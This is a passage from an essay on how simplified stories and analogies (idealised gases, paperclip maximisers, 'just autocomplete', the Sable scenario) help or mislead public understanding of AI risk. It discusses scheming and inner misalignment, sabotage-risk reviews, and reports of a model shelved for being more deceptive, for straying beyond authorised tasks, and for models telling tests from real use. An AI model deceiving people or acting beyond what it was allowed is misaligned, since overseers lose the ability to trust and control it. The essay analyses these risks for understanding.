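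Potochnik's *Abandoning Veritism* makes the same point about explanations of cooperation that biologists borrow from game theory. These explanations rest on the false assumption that a strategy spreads exactly in proportion to its success. Biologists could replace that assumption with the actual genetics of the species, but they would lose sight of a pattern that holds for both bacteria and governments.

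Both philosophers limit which false assumptions are acceptable. In *Idealization and Many Aims*, Potochnik's rule is that an assumption is acceptable when its distance from the truth doesn't matter, given its role in the account and the account's purpose. Biologists often assume that a population is infinite, which removes genetic drift, the effect of chance on which genes survive. The assumption is fine for studying natural selection but not for studying drift. If the aim is to list every important influence on a trait, whether the assumption is acceptable depends on how much drift there was. Potochnik's rule is close to the replacement test, and it gives the same reason for settling the target question first.

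Potochnik, however, is more permissive than Strevens and would let an explanation distort even a factor that made a difference to the outcome, as long as that factor is incidental to the pattern of interest. This seems right for some accounts of AI risk. To explain why a company might release a system that its own engineers distrust, a writer can describe the competition between firms and say almost nothing about how the system learned its aims, although those aims help determine whether anyone gets hurt. The account misleads only if the reader thinks it explains the whole danger.

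Sullivan and Khalifa (2019), in *Idealizations and Understanding*, give falsehoods much less credit. They think that only the true parts of an idealised model have any value for understanding, and that the false parts are merely convenient. Their main case is again the gas whose molecules never interact. A more accurate equation is available:

*PV*/*NkT* = 1 + *B*/*V* + *C*/*V*² + …

Here *T* is the temperature and *k* is a constant. The term with *B* allows for interactions between pairs of molecules, the term with *C* for interactions among three at a time, and so on. When the gas is thin and hot, the volume *V* is large for the number of molecules, so the extra terms are close to zero and the equation reduces to *PV* = *NkT*. A physicist who uses the longer equation learns that the interactions don't matter without assuming that they don't exist. That false assumption saves some work,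 but the physicist doesn't need it to understand the gas.

Sullivan and Khalifa argue that a falsehood doesn't deserve credit just because some people would never have reached the truth without it. In their deliberately silly example, people can't grasp that Einstein's IQ is irrelevant to the behaviour of gases until someone tells them that gas particles are a community of sentient beings that has banished Einstein. These people end up with a true belief, but it would be odd to praise the story for its contribution to physics. A story about a computer that is terrified of death could work in the same way. Its readers may come to believe, correctly, that an AI system with a task to finish could have some reason to avoid being switched off. But they will also believe that fear causes the problem, so they will suggest making the machine less afraid if anyone asks how engineers might prevent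 it.

Much of this dispute is about whether to call a falsehood valuable or only convenient, and Potochnik notes that both sides require some accuracy. Sullivan and Khalifa's view is the safer guide for public explanation. Elgin (2020), one of their opponents, stresses in *Replies* that scientists reason with falsehoods such as the infinite population without believing them, but most people who read about AI casually are more like the first-year student who hears about two opposing schools, and simply believe what they are told. So writers should use a true account when it is just as easy to follow, and should let readers know when they have to use a falsehood.

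### Reading a mirror correctly

Frigg and Nguyen, in *Mirrors Without Warnings*, question whether idealised models contain falsehoods. Chicago and London may be 40 centimetres apart on a world map, and the map is still accurate because its scale of one millimetre to ten miles puts the cities about 4,000 miles apart. Frigg and Nguyen call such a rule a key. A key converts a feature of the model into a feature of the thing it represents, and the two features need not be the same. A cartoonist who gives a politician an enormous nose may mean that the politician is nosy. When biologists assume an infinite population, they use the key to conclude only that the real population is large enough for drift to be negligible.

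On this view, a simplification can be accurate even though it is literally false, and correcting its wording would be like complaining that a map is too small. But the audience needs the key to interpret it correctly. A car's wing mirror makes other vehicles look further away than they are, and manufacturers often engrave a warning on the glass because drivers might read it like a bathroom mirror. Frigg and Nguyen observe that scientific models rarely carry such warnings. Students learn the keys in training, so physicists don't need to be told that the sun is not a point.

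When a researcher says that a model "wants" a high score, colleagues take this to mean that training has made score-raising behaviour more frequent, but a newspaper reader without their background may imagine something like longing. Anyone applying the replacement test here should start with what the audience is likely to understand, rather than with the words themselves or what the speaker meant by them. The two readings give the same answer about whether the model will exploit a loophole in its scoring, but they may give different answers about whether it would be cruel to retrain the model.

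Elgin has two further reservations that matter for popular writing. One is that people sometimes learn things from models that nobody expected, and no key for these can exist in advance. The other is that figurative truths don't combine as literal truths do. Physicists treat an atomic nucleus as a drop of liquid for some purposes and as something with a rigid shell for others, but nobody should conclude that it is a liquid drop with a rigid shell. People who follow the news about AI combine what they read in many places. One article may describe a single company building a single all-powerful system, a reasonable simplification for discussing whether engineers could control it. Another may describe thousands of systems competing for business, which is reasonable for discussing jobs. A reader who combines the two may imagine a future that neither writer thinks possible.

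### When experts disagree about the core truths

The replacement test relies on the best available account, and Walsh and Currie rely on research to identify the core truths, but well-informed people disagree about some of the most important premises on AI risk. If a writer says in a simplified account that superhuman AI will arrive too suddenly for anyone to respond, it is unclear whether an editor should replace this with the view of those who expect gradual progress or leave it alone.

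In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) examined where the disagreement lies, using 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast released between April 2018 and March 2026. Many leading AI researchers have appeared on this interview programme. They used several language models to extract the guests' conclusions about the risks and effects of AI and the premises behind each conclusion, including unspoken premises. They then paired optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones and looked for contradictions between them. They counted a disagreement as a root if it would remain after any other disagreement was settled.

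On existential risk, they found 106 pessimistic conclusions and 87 optimistic ones. Claims about causes made up 29% of the premises but 40% of the root disagreements, and forecasts made up 11% of the premises but 26% of the root disagreements. Facts about the present made up 39% of the premises but only 19% of the root disagreements. Another 11% of the root disagreements were about values. For example, the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable and largely agree about what AI can do now. But LeCun thinks that AI will improve gradually and that people will develop countermeasures along the way, as they have with other technologies. Yampolskiy thinks that nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence, and that humanity would get no second chance with an existential risk.

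A podcast host chose the study's guests, so the results don't show how opinion divides among AI researchers or what probabilities they would give. Language models also did most of the sorting, although two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196. Still, the pattern is helpful for identifying core truths. If these speakers are at all typical, the present-day facts are mostly undisputed, and the disagreements are about what will happen and what would cause it.

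An account of AI risk can therefore go wrong in a way that doesn't fit neatly into either of Walsh and Currie's categories. A writer who says that programmers type an AI system's goals into it line by line has told a myth, as far as most questions about misalignment are concerned, because anyone who knows how developers train these systems knows that the claim is false. But consider "AI will improve itself too fast for anyone to react" and "engineers will fix the problems as they come up, as they always have". Either could turn out to be true. The mistake is to state a disputed premise as if the matter were settled, which leaves readers more confident than the evidence allows. A writer has to replace the myth, whereas the disputed premise may need only an "if" or the name of someone who holds it. (When the target question is what researchers think, however, calling the premise settled is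 simply a myth, because the existence of the dispute is an established fact.)

An editor who can't decide which experts are right can run the test once with each side's account. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that optimists and pessimists both give the first four steps a probability of 0.8 each, but optimists put the failure of correction at 0.1 and pessimists consider it certain. The total probability is about 0.04 for the optimists and 0.41 for the pessimists, so an article that treats the failure as certain gives ten times the optimists' figure. If the article is meant to help readers decide whether the danger is worth studying, and a 1% chance is enough to justify that, the simplification is harmless whichever side is right, because both figures are above 1%. If the article is meant to tell readers how likely the catastrophe is, it should mention the disagreement. Rice describes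 a similar practice called robustness analysis, in which scientists compare models with different assumptions and place more trust in the results that all the models share.

Someone can be found to deny almost anything, so it is reasonable to count only disagreement that survives a serious exchange of arguments. Koçak and colleagues cite an earlier project in which small groups of experts with opposing views on AI risk discussed their differences for months and came only a little closer together. Disagreement that lasts through months of discussion is hard to attribute to ignorance or misunderstanding.

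Reassuring accounts can also depend on disputed premises, sometimes for their reasons rather than their conclusion. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the risk that the company's models would act on unintended aims in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe, and called it "very low, but not fully negligible". METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic had generally represented its evidence clearly in a later report on Claude Opus 4.6. In October 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were still limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.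 It judged the company's report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment.

A newspaper could fairly summarise this as "Outside reviewers agree that the risk from Anthropic's AI is low", and many readers would assume that the safety measures were working. They would still be right that the models of July 2026 were unlikely to cause a catastrophe, because METR reached the same conclusion from the models' limited ability. But the reason matters a great deal for whether the next models will be equally safe, because limited ability offers no protection once models become more capable.

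## Paperclips, shapes and autocomplete: analogies for how AI works

People who find AI frightening and people who find it harmless often picture it differently. Some imagine a machine that would turn the world into paperclips because somebody asked it for paperclips. Others imagine a creature that its makers grow without understanding, or a larger version of a phone's autocomplete. Each picture is useful for some questions about AI and misleading for others, and the replacement test can help identify which questions it suits.

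### The paperclip maximiser

The philosopher Nick Bostrom brings up paperclips twice in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), an early paper on superintelligence. He first uses them to argue that an artificial mind need not have humanlike motives. It might want only to serve humanity, with no desire to rebel. Or its sole goal might be "something completely arbitrary, such as to manufacture as many paperclips as possible", and it might resist any attempt to change that goal. He returns to paperclips when describing how the creation of a superintelligence could go wrong. Its creators might build it to serve only themselves, or well-meaning programmers might "make a big mistake in designing its goal system". In that case the machine could turn first the earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories.

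In the best-known version of the paperclip story, a company puts an AI in charge of a paperclip factory and tells it to make as many as possible, and the AI obeys too literally. CSER's *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?*, a 2014 press article on the website of a Cambridge research centre, describes a machine that collects paperclips, improves its own intelligence and eventually converts the planet. The article summarises the story as "'Harmless' goal, bad programming, end of the human race." A review of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* on the website Fourmilab jokes that the visible universe ends up as paperclips because the factory manager didn't hire a philosopher to think through the goal. In Scientific American's *AI Is an Existential Threat*, someone also gives the AI its task.

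Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks this version misses the point. He is a decision theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence. In a podcast interview published as MIRI's *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on "AI: Racing Toward the Brink"* (2018), he recalled answering somebody who thought that people shouldn't stand in the way of smarter minds, because whatever those minds created would be worthwhile. Yudkowsky worried that such a mind would end up with a "randomly rolled" goal, which it could best satisfy by making tiny molecules that happened to look like paperclips. The developers would have wanted something sensible and failed to get it, because it is technically difficult to give an AI a particular goal and make it keep that goal. He added that the first general AI will come from a research laboratory, not a factory,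 and that the people at Google are not dumb enough to tell it to make paperclips.

It is unclear who thought of the example first. Yudkowsky told Harris that as far as he knew, he had, but that it could have been Bostrom. The earliest known public mention seems to be a message Yudkowsky sent to a mailing list on 11 March 2003. Bostrom presented the paper at a conference in Baden-Baden that summer and put it online a few days later, but conference papers are usually due months in advance, so he may have written the passage before Yudkowsky sent the message. *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, an encyclopedia entry on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety researchers, has credited first Bostrom, then conversations between the two men, and then Yudkowsky, according to its edit history.

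According to the same entry, many people thought the story's lesson was about outer misalignment, in which a system is trained on the wrong goal. Yudkowsky has since said that he meant inner misalignment, in which the training goal is reasonable but the system fails to learn it.

Bostrom's own words, however, give some support to the popular reading, in which somebody sets the AI's goal. In the 2003 paper, the programmers design the goal badly, and Bostrom warns that we should be careful what we wish for from a superintelligence, because we might get it. In Salon's *Our weird robot apocalypse* (2014), he again described what might happen if people gave an AI "an explicit goal" such as maximising the number of paperclips. A journalist who writes that somebody set the goal is therefore reporting Bostrom fairly. It is unclear what Yudkowsky meant in March 2003, since his message that month mentions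 an intelligence devoted to making paperclips but not how it came by that aim.

### Two faults with different repairs

The history matters less if the question is whether a very intelligent machine could pursue something worthless. In both versions it could, and Yudkowsky has a good argument that this is possible. Suppose a visitor from another dimension offers humanity a million dollars' worth of resources for every paperclip it makes. People would make a great many, but they would also keep growing food and doing research, because a starving or ignorant civilisation makes fewer paperclips. Their competence doesn't depend on why they want the paperclips, so a machine that wanted them for their own sake could be just as competent.

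This is an argument for what Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. It shows only that such a machine is possible, not that anyone is likely to build one. The factory is a harmless caricature for that purpose, because a writer could move the machine to a laboratory, or have it make giant clocks, without changing the conclusion. The product does have to be worthless, and in MIRI's transcript Yudkowsky explains that paperclips stand for whatever would be worthless even to someone with very broad sympathies.

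The versions of the paperclip story call for different remedies. If the problem is a careless order, someone should write a better one. The factory manager could ask for a million paperclips and no more, or have a philosopher check the wording. Bostrom suggested in 2003 that people could ask a superintelligence to work out what they meant by a request. These precautions are sensible if the machine takes orders too literally, but they don't help if training has given it an aim that nobody chose. A limit in the order won't restrain a machine whose aim didn't come from the order, and a machine can understand its developers' intentions perfectly without sharing them. The developers would have to change the training or find a way to check what the system had learned. The agent in the coin experiment, for instance, hadn't misread an instruction, so to teach it to look for the coin, the researchers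 would have had to move the coin around during training.

As a guide to remedies, the factory story is a myth about inner misalignment, and it isn't a very good account of outer misalignment either. When Bostrom wrote, it was natural to imagine programmers designing a goal, and he recommended building a superintelligence with a clearly identified top goal. Today's developers reward behaviour and hope the system turns out as they intend. Outer misalignment happens when the reward is a poor measure of what they want, as when human feedback made AI systems more convincing without making them more accurate. Nobody in that experiment gave the systems an order that they took too literally. Language models are rather good at taking instructions as people mean them, which is partly why GPT-4o refused to give everyone tumours when Thorstad asked.

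Writers can still use paperclips to explain misalignment, in stories no longer than the usual one. In a story about outer misalignment, a company rewards an AI for every paperclip that a camera counts, and the AI learns to hold photographs of paperclips in front of the lens. In a story about inner misalignment, the company rewards good management at a factory where good management has always meant more paperclips. The AI learns to pursue paperclips instead of good management, and nobody notices until the company moves it to a hospital.

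The machine's single-mindedness is harder to excuse. If the only goal left out were making staples, it would be a fair idealisation, like gas molecules that never collide, since a machine that wanted both paperclips and staples would have much the same use for the world's iron. But if an AI system learned from human writing to care about many things at once, some of them might restrain it, as they restrain most people from robbing banks in Thorstad's example. Whether they would is one of the main disputes about the fourth step of the argument, at which unintended aims come into conflict with human control, and anyone who tells the story with a single goal has assumed that they would not.

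The factory version also reassures some people. Yudkowsky observes in the interview that people who respect intelligence find it hard to believe a brilliant machine would do something so pointless, while people who think of computers as lifeless find the pointlessness obvious but doubt that the machine could be so powerful. Harris cites the astronomer Neil deGrasse Tyson as an example of the second group, because Tyson had said on the podcast that he would unplug or shoot a machine that made too many paperclips. The factory story fits this group's idea of computers well, because the machine does exactly what somebody told it to do. Readers may reasonably conclude that the danger depends on a stupid order, and that sensible companies will avoid it by not giving one.

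### Shapes that fit the same lines

*Deadly by Default*, an introduction to AI risk by Duncan Sabien, comes closer to how developers train AI systems today. Sabien, who also worked at MIRI, wanted a bright high-school student to be able to follow it. In the analogy, teal lines on a page represent the tests that a system must pass in training, and a black shape that fits between them represents the system that the developers hope to get. Sabien draws other black shapes that fit the same lines equally well but look quite different everywhere else. If the developers draw more lines to close the gaps, the shape may grow out of the page into the third dimension. In Sabien's view, only the tests constrain the system: "Everything else can mutate freely."

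Unlike the factory story, the analogy captures the essential point that developers select for behaviour in a language model rather than installing a goal. Models that behave equally well in training can behave differently elsewhere.

Zack M. Davis, a programmer who writes about AI and rationality, objected that the picture leaves out inductive bias, a learning method's tendency to favour some of the solutions that fit its training data over others. A neural network has billions of weights, and a huge number of settings produce the same behaviour. Simple patterns tend to have the most settings that produce them, because they leave many weights free to vary without effect. A training algorithm that adjusts the weights until the errors are small is therefore more likely to arrive at a simple pattern than a complicated one. Drawing the shapes side by side wrongly suggests that they are equally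 likely.

Davis cited experiments suggesting that the results of training are more regular than anyone might have guessed twenty years ago. In 2018 Felix Draxler and colleagues found that they could gradually change the weights of one network into those of another from a separate training run while keeping errors low throughout. In 2022 Luca Moschella and colleagues found that networks trained on different data could arrange information so similarly that one could use another's internal representations without further training. If training could equally well produce any shape that fitted the lines, these results would be remarkable coincidences.

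If the tests were the only constraint, it would also be hard to understand why chatbots work. Users type sentences every day that nobody has written before, so the developers cannot have tested the replies. Those replies should then be arbitrary, but most are sensible. This is evidence about ordinary questions and today's systems, and Davis doesn't claim it shows that superintelligence would be safe. Davis considers the situation terrifying and thinks Sabien has explained a real danger badly.

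### Four rules for deleting a file

A small example shows how much inductive bias can matter. Suppose developers are training an AI assistant to decide whether to delete a file. The decision depends on whether the user has asked for the deletion, whether this is the only copy, and whether the file belongs to somebody else. These three yes/no questions have 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations of answers. A rule assigns "delete" or "keep" to each combination, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules.

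In training, the assistant sees six of the eight combinations. In four of them the user hasn't asked for anything, and the right answer is to keep the file. In the other two the user has asked and further copies exist, so the right answer is to delete it. Nobody thought to include a request to delete the only copy, so two cases are missing, one where the file belongs to the user and one where it belongs to somebody else. With two possible answers for each, 2 × 2 = 4 of the 256 rules fit everything the assistant has seen.

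If all four rules are equally likely, each has a 25% chance. But suppose the training method prefers rules with short descriptions. A standard way to model this is to imagine writing each rule in code by tossing a coin for every bit. The chance of producing a particular three-bit code is 1 in 8, and each additional bit halves it, so a code of length *n* gets a weight of 2⁻ⁿ. With invented lengths of 3, 6, 7 and 9 bits, the weights are 1/8, 1/64, 1/128 and 1/512, which are in the proportion 64 : 8 : 4 : 1. The simplest rule therefore has a chance of 64/77, or about 83%.

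| Rule that fits the six cases | Length in bits | Equal weights | Weighted by length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete whenever the user asks | 3 | 25% | 83% |
| Delete when asked, except the only copy | 6 | 25% | 10% |
| Delete when asked, except somebody else's only copy | 7 | 25% | 5% |
| Delete when asked, except the user's own only copy | 9 | 25% | 1% |

The preference for short rules makes the result much easier to predict, but not necessarily safer. The chance of getting an assistant that deletes files on request rises from 25% to 83%, while the chance of getting one that spares the only copy of anything falls from 25% to 10%. The developers seem more likely to have wanted the second assistant. A training method can therefore reliably produce the wrong rule.

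The developers can improve their chances, however, if they think of the right example to add. Suppose they add a seventh case, in which a user asks the assistant to delete the only copy of the user's own file and the right answer is to keep it. This rules out two of the four rules, including the simplest. The intended rule and the longest one remain, with weights of 8 to 1, so the developers now have an 89% chance of getting the rule they wanted. With equal weights, the chance would be only 50%.

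These percentages aren't estimates for real systems. The weighting comes from a theory about idealised computers, and it isn't obvious that it applies to neural networks. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, criticise a related argument that AI systems will probably become schemers, which deceive people about their aims while planning to gain power. The argument is roughly that there are more possible schemers than honest systems because schemers could have many different goals. When a reader raised the coin-tossing model in the comments, one of the two replied that they saw no reason to expect reasoning about such computers to apply to neural networks at all. The example still shows that one can infer little about the probabilities of possible results from a count of them without knowing how training selects among them.

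Belrose and Pope were criticising a report on scheming by Joe Carlsmith, who prefers a looser argument. He argues that nobody knows which goals training favours, that many goals would give a capable system a reason to scheme, and that this much uncertainty should worry people. This seems a fair reason to investigate, but it doesn't support any particular estimate of how likely scheming is. One critic of counting arguments says that of all the possible strings of DNA that would produce a creature as intelligent as a mouse, hardly any would give it legs, but legs are common because natural selection favours them. Researchers would need to know whether training favours harmlessness in a similar way.

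### Whether the conclusion survives

Sabien accepted that the bias towards simple patterns is real and offers a little hope, but thought it too weak to remove the problem. Sabien argued that developers should have to show that they have constrained a system in every way that matters, and that they have barely begun. A colleague at MIRI added that the simplest pattern in the data may look bizarre to people, because data contain regularities that people don't notice. For example, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues (2019), whose work Davis had brought up, found that image classifiers often rely on patterns that help to identify a picture's contents but mean nothing to a human viewer. Altering those patterns can make a classifier mislabel a picture that looks unchanged to people. On this view, Sabien's conclusion stands because developers still can't tell what they will get.

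Davis replied that an argument can be bad even if its conclusion is true. All squares and all rectangles are quadrilaterals, but it doesn't follow that all squares are rectangles, although they are. The two sides also disagreed about how technical one should be when writing for the public. By the replacement test, MIRI's reply and Davis's objection are both partly right. If the question is whether a system can pass its tests and still do something unintended elsewhere, the shapes are a caricature, because the answer is yes with or without inductive bias. If the question is how likely that is, leaving out the bias can change the answer from 25% to 83% or to 10%.

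The omission matters even more to a reader who wants to know what developers can do. Someone who believes that anything not tested can vary freely will think that choosing better training examples is nearly hopeless, because the shape can always grow into another dimension. Davis thinks the real difficulty is that developers don't know which lines to draw and may reward the wrong thing, especially once AI systems train other AI systems on machine-written data faster than people can inspect it. Sabien thinks that drawing the right lines would not be enough, so this part of the dispute is about an unsettled premise as well as a faulty illustration.

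Inductive bias isn't difficult to explain in a popular article. Davis mentions a box behind a tree. If you see brown cardboard sticking out on both sides of the trunk at the same height, you assume there is one box, although two would also fit what you can see. A soap film would be a better picture than Sabien's shapes. When someone dips a bent wire frame in soapy water, the wire touches the film only at its edges, but the whole film pulls into a surface with as little area as possible. Someone who wants a different shape has to bend the wire. The comparison overstates what AI researchers know, because physicists know the law that soap films follow and nobody knows the corresponding law for neural networks nearly as well.

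### Evolution, and "grown, not built"

Sabien compares training to a sped-up version of natural selection. Evolution favoured people who left many descendants, but the people it produced care more about sex than about reproduction, and they invented condoms. This is an excellent caricature for the question of whether a process that selects for one thing can produce a creature that pursues another. It also has the same structure as the coin experiment. Where our ancestors evolved, sex led to children often enough that a desire for sex was nearly as good as a desire for children, just as the agent could find the coin by going to the same spot. Contraception then let people have sex without having children.

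The comparison is a much weaker guide to how likely misalignment is. Evolution relies on random mutations and keeps the ones that help. A training algorithm starts from random weights, but then calculates how each weight should change to reduce the error, and adjusts billions of them at once. Developers also choose the examples. They can write billions if necessary, including examples of situations they expect the system to meet only later, whereas our ancestors could not have adapted to condoms, which did not yet exist. Davis suggests imagining how long it would take to breed a dog that spoke perfect English. Training has produced fluent English in a few months. This doesn't guarantee that developers will choose the right examples, but it does mean that we can't judge their chances by evolution's record.

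The phrase "grown, not built" makes a similar comparison more briefly. Sabien writes that modern AI systems are grown or evolved more than designed. When Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, were interviewed on Harris's podcast, Making Sense, one of them also likened the work to growing an organism. Engineers do design much of an AI system, such as the number of layers in the network and the procedure for adjusting the weights, but they don't choose the billions of final weights. So the phrase is a fair correction for someone who thinks programmers write an AI system's aims into it.

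In *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026), Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, who leads OpenAI's safety work, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks that people had authorised. OpenAI can't have wanted a model like that, but it had to test the finished product to find out how it behaved, whereas a bridge builder would expect to know before construction whether a bridge will hold.

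But OpenAI found these faults before release and held the model back, which counts against a gloomier reading of the phrase. *Deadly by Default* maintains that, since nobody can read a system's purpose from its code, the only way to be confident about it is to release the system and see what happens. Tests can evidently catch some misalignment before then. It is less clear how much they miss, particularly when models can often tell a test from real use. In November OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195* (2026).

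People also take "grown" to mean that the inside of an AI system is a complete mystery. This was close to the truth when Sabien wrote about the systems of 2024, and the essay predicted that understanding them thoroughly would take years, if not decades. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside neural networks, have since made progress. One obstacle was the standard view that a neuron, one of the network's simple processing units, typically responds to a mix of unrelated concepts. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire disputed this in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), estimating that roughly 90% of the neurons in one openly available language model have one main job, if one counts a neuron's positive and negative signals separately. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026), Anthropic's researchers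 found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at the same time.

Given these findings, "nobody has any idea what is going on in there" is a poor answer to whether researchers can look inside a model. But researchers can't yet use the findings to determine what a model is aiming at. Similarly, a visitor to a large company could learn what nine out of ten employees do and still not know that the board was planning to take over a competitor. A writer can fairly say that researchers understand many parts of a model but not the whole.

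Comparing AI development to gardening can also mislead people about who is responsible for the result, because people seldom blame a gardener for the weather. An AI system's developers choose its training text, rewards, tests and release date, and the word "grown" makes these choices easy to forget.

### "Just autocomplete"

The phrase "just autocomplete" usually serves to calm people down. It is a good caricature for explaining why a fluent answer may be wrong. It correctly describes pre-training, in which a model practices predicting text, and how a finished model typically writes, one small piece at a time, choosing each piece based on everything before it. People who know this will be less surprised when a chatbot invents a quotation, because pre-training makes likely continuations more frequent, and a false quotation can be a very likely continuation.

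Calling a language model autocomplete leaves out what developers do after pre-training. In one common method, people rate the model's answers, and the developers train a second model to predict the ratings. The language model then writes many more answers, the second model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. A penalty keeps the language model from drifting too far from what it learned in pre-training. This training shapes the model to produce answers that score well, which may not appear on any web page, so it is no longer estimating how an average web page would continue.

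Even without that second stage, "just" would be a mistake, because it infers a limit on ability from the form of the task. Mathematicians also write their proofs one symbol at a time. The natural continuation of "3,847 × 291 =" is "1,119,477", and a system that hasn't memorised the answer has to work it out. There are about 8 × 10¹⁹ possible pairs of ten-digit numbers, too many for a program to have memorised all their products. A program that reliably gave the right answers would have to contain some method of multiplication, however strange. Training may not find such a method, but the task of predicting text doesn't rule it out.

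How far such systems can go is a factual question, and the answer changed considerably in November 2026. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge had found the proof with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). It was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, the maintainers of Lean and its mathematics library certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a statement about the limits of efficient calculation that had been open since the late 1970s. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, noted in *I've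 been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that both came with Lean versions.

The computer checks matter because the usual complaint about autocomplete is that it produces text that merely sounds right. Lean rejects a proof with one invalid step, even if every mathematician who reads it is convinced. The models also couldn't have copied the answer, since nobody had one. Philosophers can still debate whether Claude really understands prime numbers, but that doesn't affect the first step in the argument about AI risk, which is that AI systems surpass people at consequential tasks.

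In Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge describes guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". A defender of the autocomplete comparison could therefore point out that the proof isn't evidence that Claude would have found it alone. But phone autocomplete would not have been much help to Alpöge, and a reader who relied on the comparison would have predicted that no such collaboration could succeed. The comparison is easier to defend as a warning about unchecked text. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model and withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Human mathematicians make sign errors too, but it's still true that fluent writing doesn't guarantee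 correctness.

Anyone who says "just autocomplete" when the question is what AI might become able to do is therefore telling a myth. The phrase makes the first step of the argument, and so the whole catastrophe, look impossible.

Davis makes a more careful argument for reassurance, suggesting that today's language models seem fairly safe for much the same reason that text from the internet is safe. They have learned mostly from human writing, so they tend to reproduce what is in it, including a good deal of ordinary decency. The proofs don't refute this argument, which is about aims rather than ability. But it applies only as long as imitation remains the main source of a model's behaviour. As developers rely more on rewards and less on human writing, Davis expects the risk of rewarding the wrong thing to grow. The argument also doesn't cover cases where the text itself does the damage. For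 example, if developers connect a model to a program that carries out its commands, the files will be deleted when the model predicts the words "delete all files".

The paperclip story has a version about the Riemann hypothesis. In the Alignment Forum's entry, an AI whose goal is to solve the problem might convert all the matter it can reach into computer processors. Claude has now helped to solve it, and nobody has reported anything of the kind. This is a counterexample to the idea that an AI capable of proving the Riemann hypothesis would destroy the world if somebody asked it to try. It doesn't refute the thought experiment itself, which concerns a much more powerful machine with no other goal.

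## Stories that describe a single future

The paperclip maximiser has hardly any plot, but longer stories about AI need one, so their writers have to settle details that an argument can leave open. The AI needs a name and an owner, something has to go wrong on a particular day, and the people in charge have to react in a specific way. Each choice makes the future easier to picture but also makes the story less probable, because a series of events can't be more likely than any single event in it. If a story contains twelve such choices, and each has a 70% chance of being right given the ones before it, the whole story has a 0.7¹², or about 1.4%, chance of coming true.

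People tend to judge a story more likely when it has more detail, although adding detail cannot make it more likely. In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published experiments on this mistake, which they called the conjunction fallacy. One group of students estimated the chance that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than a thousand people that year. Another group estimated the chance that an earthquake in California would cause such a flood. The average estimate was 3.1% for the earthquake version and 2.2% for the general one, although every flood in California is also a flood in North America. Professional forecasters also judged a complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union more than three times as likely when the question included a Soviet invasion of Poland.

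The earthquake gives the flood a cause, and people seem to have judged how well the events fitted together instead of how many ways they could happen. A scenario about AI is a long series of causes and effects, so a well-written one will probably convince its readers more than it should.

### Sable

Part II of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published in September 2025, is the story of an AI called Sable. A company called Galvanic builds Sable and sets it to work on a large set of mathematics problems. Sable escapes the company's control and expands, a pandemic spreads around the world in several waves, and humanity dies out.

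*Resources for Part II*, on the book's website, states that the scenario "isn't a prediction". Yudkowsky and Soares add that each turn in the plot may be plausible by itself, but that just a few together make the whole path very unlikely. In *Why did you pick this setup?* they explain that they set the story in the near future because it was easier to write, not because they are sure the danger is near. They call the result "more plausible, and thus less realistic", since they expect the real future to contain details too odd for fiction, much as someone in 1925 would have struggled to believe a true account of social media and obesity.

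Steven Adler's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* sets out the book's distinction between hard calls and easy calls. When superintelligence will arrive, which technique will produce it and how it would defeat people are hard calls, and the book makes none of them. An easy call concerns only the outcome. For example, anyone can predict that the chess program Stockfish will beat a beginner, even without being able to predict the moves. The book's easy call is that a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would acquire aims nobody intended, that living people would be in the way of those aims, and that it would be able to kill them all.

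The improbability of Sable's story is therefore no objection to the book's conclusion. If there were a hundred equally detailed stories, each with a 0.5% chance of coming true, and all of them ended in extinction, the chance of extinction would be 50%. But one story can't show that the other ninety-nine end that way, and somebody has to show it. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this, writing that ten or a hundred stories would be more convincing and that the case has to rest on the arguments in Part I.

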